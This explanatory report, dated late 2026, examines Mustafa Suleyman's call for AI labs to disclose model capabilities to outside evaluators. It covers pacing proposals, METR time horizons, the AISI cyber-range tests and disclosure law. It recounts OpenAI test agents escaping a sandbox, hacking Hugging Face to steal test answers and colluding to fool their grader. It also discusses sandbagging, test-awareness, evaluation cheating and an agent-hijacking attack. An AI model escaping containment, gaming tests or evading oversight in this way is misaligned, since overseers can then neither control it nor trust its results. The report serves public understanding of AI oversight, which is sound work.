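# Mustafa Suleyman's September 2026 call for leading AI labs to coordinate on safety

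## What did Suleyman say, and what prompted it?

Mustafa Suleyman is the chief executive of Microsoft AI, the division that develops Microsoft's own AI models. On 14 September 2026 the business magazine Fortune published an interview in which he urged the top AI labs to coordinate on safety, which he said meant telling responsible outsiders how capable their models are. Six days before the interview was published, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and publicly warned that AI could kill everyone, and two days before it, the leaders of four rival labs had called for slower development. Suleyman's request was narrower than theirs and left out more details.

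Suleyman helped found DeepMind in 2010 with Demis Hassabis, a childhood friend. Google bought the company in 2014, and Suleyman became its head of applied AI before leaving in 2019, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation that has interviewed him. He then co-founded another AI company, Inflection AI. In September 2023, while running Inflection, he set out to convince Silicon Valley and Washington that governments should license powerful AI systems, as Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reports. *The Coming Wave*, the book he co-wrote that year, lists audits of models' capabilities among ten ways to contain the technology, so the idea he put to Fortune was at least three years old.

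A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier lab is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An agent is an AI model that takes actions over many steps, such as running code or using websites, rather than only answering questions. Alignment means making a model reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. A third-party evaluator is a public or private organization outside a lab that tests the lab's models or checks its safety practices.

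### Summer 2026

Others had called for coordination earlier that year. On 4 June Anthropic published a blog post by its co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who heads its research institute, on the prospect of AI systems that design and build their own successors, known as recursive self-improvement. The company wanted the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. Clark and Favaro wanted a way for labs to verify that their rivals had slowed down, so that none could secretly use a pause to get ahead. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* records a sceptical reception. OpenAI had taken a different position the day before. It held that democratic governments should set the rules and that no single lab or company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry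 coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development*.

The Hugging Face incident followed, and it was the only event Suleyman cited to Fortune. OpenAI had been running cybersecurity tests on its own models in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should have kept them off the internet. Two of the models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, found a previously unknown software flaw and escaped through it. They then used stolen credentials and further exploits to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI technology, to get the answers to the test. Nolan (2026) writes in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own testing, a delay that matters for any disclosure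 scheme.

OpenAI disclosed the breach in July and let three researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They found that around 1,200 agents had worked together to cheat on the tests. Reuters puts the number behind the hack at roughly 700; the larger figure presumably covers all the cheating. The agents delegated work to one another and tried to fool the automated system that graded them, and some accepted their own failure for the benefit of what they called the swarm. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote afterwards that the episode felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The investigation produced the fullest outside account of the incident, but OpenAI restricted its scope. Although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months, OpenAI confined METR's inquiry to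 the week of the attack on Hugging Face and gave the team only a few days in its offices, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading labs signed a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of model capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools that pacing would need, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself. The next day OpenAI's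 chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had raised the need to pace AI with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the statement's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

In a letter on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further, calling on all frontier labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). They thought coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe.

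### From 8 to 14 September

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training. In a series of posts on X that drew more than 125 million views, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he had been at Anthropic for only four months and told Axios he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat a competitor, but feared what the pressure to race would do later. He also argued that warning shots such as the one involving Hugging Face had made pacing agreements between US labs more viable, according to passages in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*.

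A public reply from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, probably turned the resignation into an industry crisis. He said Coxon was correct about what many researchers at the two labs believe, and estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). People at OpenAI were saying similar things in more measured terms. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, and the company had paused parts of its frontier development after the Hugging Face breach, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) noted that week.

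In an interview on Friday 11 September, Fortune's editor-in-chief, Alyson Shontell, asked Altman why he did not get into a room with Amodei, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Hassabis, now chairman of Google DeepMind, and work out a plan. "I think that will happen," he said, but he declined to announce private discussions in advance. He said no more about a pact, though Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, took his answer to mean that one to slow development might be close. Altman also said he did not think the industry could push capabilities much further without more progress on alignment and on understanding what models are doing.

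Amodei published his essay the next morning. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, there are two reasons for the change of mind. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building the next generation, and this could outrun human understanding and control. The other reason was Hugging Face. Nobody had been hurt and the economic damage was minimal, he conceded. But a swarm with greater capabilities and the same degree of misalignment might, in six to twelve months, be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps:

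1. Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access. These embedded evaluators verify that the lab keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of the training process as well as of finished models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and called on governments to require it of the other frontier labs.
2. Frontier labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult for competitors and would need government support.
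3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance.

The steps need not come in strict order, but Amodei regarded embedded evaluators as the key to making any pacing promise verifiable. He wanted labs to continue training models but take adequate time to align and safeguard them, with outsiders confirming that they had. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He also wanted the slowdown to be no longer than US companies' lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead.

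*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the replies to Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. New York time. Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later, Altman agreed at 12:30, and at 7 p.m. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Late that night David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they would not, he said, the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture or an election stunt. That same weekend, President Trump dismissed the doomsday scenarios as exaggerated.

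Microsoft had not been involved so far. On Monday 14 September it released a draft code of conduct for its own models, which had taken five or six months to develop. Among other things, the code would forbid the models to resist correction or shutdown. Suleyman gave interviews about it to Fortune and Reuters.

### What he told Fortune

*Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) is a short article, and only part of it is in Suleyman's own words. Suleyman began with the speed of progress. He said that a few years ago models struggled to produce one coherent sentence, and that now they write flawless code and breach systems, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

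Suleyman dismissed Hubinger's estimate as "not really a helpful frame". He was objecting to the framing, and offered no lower number of his own. He has for years disliked talk of extinction odds while taking loss of control seriously. In 2023 he called talk of AI as an existential threat a "completely bonkers distraction" from a hundred or so more practical issues (Confino, 2023, *AI’s existential threat is a ‘completely bonkers distraction’*), but in the same month he was campaigning for the containment and licensing of powerful AI. In 2026, after dismissing Hubinger's estimate, he said that people were genuinely concerned about the pace of progress and that the industry did not agree enough on building only what it could control. Three days earlier, Altman had treated the same number differently, telling Fortune that a 10% risk of catastrophe was not acceptable.

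Suleyman also said that he and other lab chiefs had been discussing safety and the pace of development for years. If so, those discussions had not settled the practical questions, which he went on to list as open. He declined to say whether Microsoft was involved in any forthcoming pact. One can't infer much from that either way, but Shontell's question to Altman had named Anthropic, SpaceX and Google DeepMind but not Microsoft, and none of the four leaders who endorsed pacing on the Saturday worked at Microsoft.

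Suleyman then said, "Now's the time for coordination," which he defined as "disclosing how capable your models are to responsible third parties." He added that "we" were calling for this, presumably meaning Microsoft.

Suleyman's definition of coordination is unusual. Amodei's essay uses the word for its second and third steps, in which companies and then governments agree on standards and limits. Suleyman used it for something closer to Amodei's easier first step, which includes disclosure to outsiders and which a lab can take alone, as Anthropic had just done. He also asked for less than that step does. Amodei's embedded evaluator watches how a lab trains and safeguards its models from day to day, whereas Suleyman's third party learns how capable the models are.

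He had reservations about embedded evaluators too. Labs had floated the idea for years, he said, but four questions were still open: who the neutral third party would be, what its work inside a lab would involve, when it would begin, and how to settle the details with regulators. Anthropic and OpenAI have since made headway on the first two, but the list was fair that Monday. The nearest thing to a precedent from the summer was METR's few days inside OpenAI, which had shown how much such work depends on who writes the terms.

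### What the sentence leaves open

Read literally, Suleyman's definition could require very little of a lab or a great deal. A lab would disclose its model's capabilities to a third party if it gave benchmark scores to a friendly consultancy the day after launch, or if it gave a government agency months of access to an unfinished model. The word "responsible" might rule out the consultancy, but Suleyman did not say who decides which third parties are responsible.

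The Hugging Face incident, Suleyman's own example, is a good test of what the definition would need to contain, including which capabilities count. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially things that could cause serious harm, and a good one would have shown an outsider that OpenAI's models were strong hackers. OpenAI more or less knew that already, since it was measuring their hacking ability when the agents got out. People were alarmed because the agents used that skill on a target nobody had given them, which a report on capabilities alone could omit. Amodei's argument depends on separating capability from alignment, since he feared a swarm that was more capable but no better aligned.

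The timing of disclosure matters just as much. The more capable of the two models involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a duty to disclose at release would not have covered it. Suleyman did not say whether "your models" includes the ones a lab keeps to itself. This looks to me like the largest gap in a proposal about the most capable systems.

Suleyman's sentence also doesn't specify what the third party would do if it concluded that a model was dangerous. It could publish the finding, warn a regulator, ask for a delay or do nothing. When something goes wrong, Amodei's evaluators at least report incidents and check the lab's conduct against its promises.

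### Disclosure and slowing down

Disclosure would make an agreement to slow down easier to police. If a lab slows down without telling anyone, its rivals have no reason to believe it has. Anthropic's June proposal depended on verification, and repeated disclosures to the same outsider would show roughly how fast each lab's models were improving. But a lab could disclose everything about its models and still train bigger ones at full speed, so disclosure would not itself be an agreement to slow down. Suleyman did not spell out such an agreement.

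Suleyman had several chances to say whether the labs should slow down. The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* reports that when Reuters asked him about pacing on the day of the Fortune interview, he answered that it was a good time for everybody to have the conversation and "take a breath". He called Hugging Face a warning shot and said that the labs should coordinate to keep control of the technology, which explains the purpose of coordination but doesn't address speed.

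By the end of the week the industry had split. Altman had said that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, while Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that each company should judge its own risks and set its own pace. Suleyman appeared on CNBC on Friday 18 September, two days after OpenAI had disclosed further cases of misbehaving agents. He called the labs' alarm responsible, and neither over-alarmist nor self-interested. "Regulation is not a nasty, dangerous word," he said, adding that societies normally come to trust a product through standards bodies that bring together industry, the public, consumer protection and Congress. The headline of Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident* goes further than his quoted remarks, in which he praised the debate about slowing down without taking a side.

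Asianet Newsable's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns Giving Artificial Intelligence Sense Of 'Rights'* reports that, in the CNBC interview, Suleyman compared the responsibility of AI developers with that of carmakers whose vehicles turn out to be defective. That kind of accountability would help enforce disclosure, but he did not connect the two, and carmakers usually become liable after the sale. Speaking to CNN days later, he described regulation as a matter of shared norms and standards and said, "It shouldn't have to slow us down." That remark, reported in NDTV Profit's *Microsoft AI Chief Says China Isn't Excuse To Forego Regulation*, is the clearest sign that he saw safety rules as separate from a slowdown.

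His position had hardened by 30 November, when he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it" (quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026). This is a condition for stopping, which the September definition lacked. Applying it requires determining whether a model is aligned, and knowing the model's capabilities is not enough to do that.

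## What does it mean to disclose how capable a model is?

A lab has to test a frontier model to learn what it can do, because nobody can tell from its code. Under Suleyman's proposal, labs would therefore mostly disclose test results, along with the information outsiders need to judge the quality of the tests.

Evaluators first choose which harmful ability to test. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) takes its list from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. Evaluators can't carry out the real harm, so they build substitute tasks. This is fairly easy for hacking, since they can set up a computer network and let the model attack it. For biological weapons, they have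 to use exam questions or harmless laboratory work, which resemble the real harm much less closely.

Evaluators then try to get the best performance they can from the model, which they call elicitation. A language model only produces text, so they connect it to a scaffold, software that lets it run commands and see the results. They may ask the lab to switch off the safeguards that make the public version refuse some requests, and they decide how many tokens (the word fragments models read and write) it may use. METR adjusts its set-up on a small group of practice tasks before measuring performance on a separate, larger group, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

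If a program can check the answers, a model can be scored by counting the ones it gets right. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, sorts its challenges on real software and hardware by difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solves 63% of the easy challenges and 39% of the hard ones. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solves 14% and 17%, respectively. Neither model solves any challenges in the top tier.

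Finally, the lab compares the result with a threshold. It should have set the threshold in advance, because a lab that has just spent heavily on a model will be tempted to find any score acceptable. Thresholds usually describe what a model could do in the real world, which a test score doesn't measure directly. In the safety framework that OpenAI published in April 2025, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. No score on Irregular's challenges is equivalent to that, so somebody has to judge whether the evidence shows that a model has reached the threshold. An outsider who receives only the verdict can't check that judgement.

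### METR's time horizon

The best-known measure of general capability is the 50% time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR. It is the length of the tasks that a model completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long they take a human expert.

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. To find a task's length, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do it as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The model then attempts each task six times.

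Suppose an imaginary model produced the results below. The data are invented, and far smaller than METR's.

| Time a human expert needs | Successes in 6 attempts | Observed rate | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 6 | 100% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 83% | 89% |
| 2 hours | 4 | 67% | 66% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 33% | 34% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 17% | 11% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 0% | 3% |

The horizon lies somewhere between two and four hours. To locate it, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls smoothly from near 100% to near zero. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve predicts success from the logarithm of the task's length, so each doubling counts as one equal step. With t as the length in hours, the chance of success is

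p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log₂ t)).

Here b sets how sharply success drops with each doubling of task length, and a shifts the whole curve towards longer or shorter tasks. Fitting means finding the a and b that make the observed successes and failures most probable. For the invented data, a is about 2.06 and b is about 1.37. The chance of success is 50% where the exponent is zero, at log₂ t = a/b ≈ 1.5, so t is about 2 hours 50 minutes. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which on this curve is about 1 hour 24 minutes. Its real calculation also gives tasks different weights and includes a confidence interval.

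A 2-hour-50-minute horizon refers to how long the tasks take a person, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. GPT-5's horizon was around 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The person in the comparison is someone new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an employee who knew the code would be quicker.

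On 20 November 2026 METR published new figures based on harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure had been about an hour, and Bloom and colleagues had measured a doubling time of around seven months. The increase from one hour to 27 is nearly five doublings in twenty months.

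Models did worse on work that called for judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in those human times, as large as the usual spread between people, would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AIs, and found that tasks hardly get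 harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A regulator who wrote "40 hours" into a rule would be relying on a rather uncertain number. It would be safer to ask whether a lab's models were improving faster than last year.

There is also a large gap between these tasks and ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If so, their success rate fell below 50% on tasks of only a few hours, compared with METR's figure of 27 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam takes figures like these as proof that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do. *How good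 are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) offers some support. Six leading models tried real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

Naam is probably right about how capable models are now, but too relaxed about how fast they are improving. OpenAI's success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks was 23% in March, so it had doubled in seven months. A model also doesn't need to be a good colleague to be dangerous, because models excel at well-defined tasks, and some of these, such as breaking into a network, are dangerous.

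### A simulated company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, runs its hacking tests on simulated networks called cyber ranges. An earlier range, "The Last Ones", had about 20 machines and a planted chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimated would take an expert roughly 20 hours to complete. In May 2026, AISI reported that a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. The model also solved a second range, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

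So the institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security architecture. The range has separate systems for corporate, management and research accounts, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. Nobody deliberately left a way in. A model began with no login details, on a machine that could reach the network. The institute told it to recover a scrambled form of the research administrator's password, which an attacker can reuse to log in, and gave it no hints.

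AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, announced that both OpenAI models had solved the cyber range in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, with a twelfth cut short by an unrelated fault, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median run of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses, tested them with experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity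 test in five hours*.

The institute published a long list of caveats, and the more important ones concern the test conditions. It had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures the models' capability rather than what a customer could get them to do. No security team was watching, and 15 hours is a long time for an intruder to go unnoticed. A Windows feature that protects stored credentials was off because it clashed with the simulation. This may well have helped the models, since the goal of the test was to obtain a credential. Unlike most companies' networks, the test network was small and had no cloud services.

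The most awkward caveat is that an error in the router's settings let the models disguise their connections as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. In effect, the test began with the network already partly compromised, so it provides little evidence about whether the models could have got that far themselves. The error does not explain the difference between models, though, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably could have exploited it too and made no progress.

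OpenAI had rated both models "Critical" for cybersecurity, and the behaviour the institute saw supports that rating, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*. That behaviour closely matches the wording of the threshold, as both involve a defended target, a broad goal and new methods. But the target was simulated, and Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation. He did think it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided.

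A one-line disclosure that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% would leave out nearly everything in the last four paragraphs. A third party would need the methods and caveats to judge how meaningful the score was.

### Why a score can mislead

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out. In 2026 AISI found that raising the limit on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured capability and how fast frontier models appear to improve. So two evaluators who set different limits could test the same model honestly and report different abilities. The institute thinks better scaffolding or a human guide could improve on Zero Energy's results, which makes them low estimates.

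Cheating, by contrast, raises scores. In July the institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR uses software to flag runs that may involve cheating, then has several people review them. The Hugging Face break-in was an extreme case of cheating.

A model may also recognise the test and behave differently, perhaps even failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score is therefore reassuring only if the model was trying to do well. In April 2026 AISI described placing an open-source agent in a closed environment on its own research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one human operator and a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows how hard it is to keep a capable agent from knowing where it is, though not that the agent would have used the knowledge to deceive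 anyone.

The last problem is that models become too capable for existing tests to measure. If the next version of the invented model above succeeded in every attempt at every task, the data would contain no failures, and the 50% point could lie almost anywhere beyond 16 hours. METR came close to this situation in early 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even its newly expanded set of tasks as nearly saturated. By May, METR was warning readers on its website not to rely on any measurement above 16 hours.

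November's harder tasks have delayed the need for replacements, but replacements are expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist time and easily cost more than a million dollars. Horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so tasks of that length might not stay hard for long.

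Capability tests are most useful as evidence that a model can't do something, and this weakens that evidence. When models were failing the tests, a lab could disclose the failures and outsiders could worry a little less. A perfect score shows only that the model's limit is somewhere above the test.

### What a lab can share, and how much outsiders can see

Test scores are the easiest thing for a lab to disclose. A lab gives up more by disclosing the methods behind them, because they reveal how it gets the best work out of its models. Incident reports are embarrassing, but they are the only disclosures that show what models did outside tests. OpenAI has also begun publishing how much its agents help with its own research, and thinks labs should be legally required to report signs that AI is speeding up AI development.

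Information about unreleased models and training plans is the most sensitive, and also the most useful to anyone who wants a warning before a capability reaches the public. A plan to train a much larger model would give outsiders the earliest notice, but competitors would also want to see it.

A third party's access determines what it can check. With an ordinary account, it can query a finished model and see roughly what customers see. If the lab cooperates, the third party can test the model without safeguards, as AISI did with the two Astras. In either case, it can't see how the lab made the model or what else the lab has.

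METR had somewhat more information when it assessed GPT-5 before its release in 2025. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's reasoning helped show that it was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions meant to confirm that the results weren't misleading. Outsiders can examine the model's reasoning for themselves to some extent, but they have to take OpenAI's word for the checklist answers.

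METR examined Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it saw data on training and computing power and results from unreleased models, and it interviewed staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7 times alongside one of its models. METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models, which disclosure at release would miss.

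The public got much less, because Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the removals made METR's work harder to check. McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to achieve it and so add to the risk METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, but it also suits a company guarding trade secrets. Suleyman asked only for disclosure to third parties, and Anthropic met that standard, but everyone else has to trust METR. Embedded evaluators would have deeper access than METR had, and for longer.

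### Passing findings to someone who can act

Two years before Suleyman's interview, O'Brien and colleagues worked out how a third party could use what it learns. They borrowed the idea from cybersecurity, where a researcher who finds a flaw in a product usually tells the maker privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to fix it.

In this scheme, a "finder", which may be a lab or an independent researcher, discovers that a model has a dangerous capability and reports it to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to "defenders", mainly the agencies responsible for the threatened area, but also AI companies and the firms that supply computing power. The public learns about the capability later. In one worked example, a lab finds a new hacking ability in a model before release and reports it early, so the government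 and AI developers can use that ability to strengthen critical infrastructure before attackers have it.

The analogy with software flaws is imperfect because a maker can fix a flaw, but nobody can make an ability impossible again once a model has it. Other labs will probably reach the same ability within months. Early reporting gives defenders time, and its value depends on how quickly they can use that time.

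Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought that current definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague duties could lead labs to send the coordinator too many reports to avoid liability, or to hold back reports that might fall outside legal protection. The scheme also assumes that good evaluation methods exist and will improve, which looks more optimistic after 2026 than it did in 2024. O'Brien and colleagues went further than Suleyman by suggesting that some things other than capabilities might be worth reporting, such as a model's propensity to cause extreme harm.

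Little seems to have come of the proposal in its original form. It was meant to strengthen reporting duties under Biden's executive order, which required developers to tell the government about planned training runs and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. There is no public sign that Congress has appointed a coordinator.

British practice comes closer. AISI acted as finder in the Zero Energy test, and on the day AISI published, the NCSC told organisations to patch vulnerabilities within hours and to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The NCSC also expected freely downloadable models to match the Astras' hacking skills during 2027, so organisations still have something to prepare for. But OpenAI had already released both models, so companies got good advice without the private head start that the American scheme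 was meant to provide.

### What the law requires

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that labs still decide whether to give access to private evaluators such as METR, though rules on independent auditing are slowly taking shape. Existing laws mainly require a lab to describe its own assessments and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. As enacted, the law requires these larger companies to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved. They must also send the state's Office of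 Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. This requirement covers some of the unreleased models that Suleyman's sentence may not have included. But the companies write these summaries themselves, and the law doesn't require them to have an outsider check the work.

SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the agents were being tested, though not for deception, so lawyers could argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the incident.

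New York's RAISE Act will add a shorter deadline, giving developers 72 hours to report a safety incident once they have determined that one occurred. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. It was not yet in force in early December 2026 and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

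Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Providers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter sends the AI Office a report on each such model, including the evaluation results, before putting it on the European market, and in most cases brings in independent external evaluators. A provider that doesn't sign has to satisfy the AI Office by other means.

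The AI Act goes furthest. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ training operations, even if training hasn't finished. The Commission can also demand access to a model and evaluate it itself, and under the act's timetable, it could start fining developers of these models in August 2026. But most of the duties apply to models that a company puts on the market, so a prototype it never meant to sell, like the one that broke into Hugging Face, might be largely exempt.

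## Who could be the "responsible third party"?

The day after Fortune published Suleyman's interview, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark admitted to NPR that the labs had nobody suitable to disclose to. "We don't have a third party that can validate what we're saying," he said, as WYSO's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026) reports. Suleyman had listed four remaining tasks: find a neutral third party, define embedded evaluation, set a start date and settle the details with regulators.

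The start date was easier to settle than the other questions. By 15 October six METR employees had desks at Anthropic, and on 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups. But the two labs mean different things by embedded evaluation, critics dispute whether the evaluators are neutral, and regulators have hardly been involved.

### Government institutes

Government testers are the obvious neutral choice because taxpayers fund them and they have nothing to sell. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it published its first model evaluation, jointly with its British counterpart, AISI. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model, an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 36% of the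 apprentice-level cybersecurity tasks. In 2026, AISI observed models breaking into Zero Energy.

Both institutes have the necessary skill. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI attacked ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws, which it at first thought were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. The attack could have let someone control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites.

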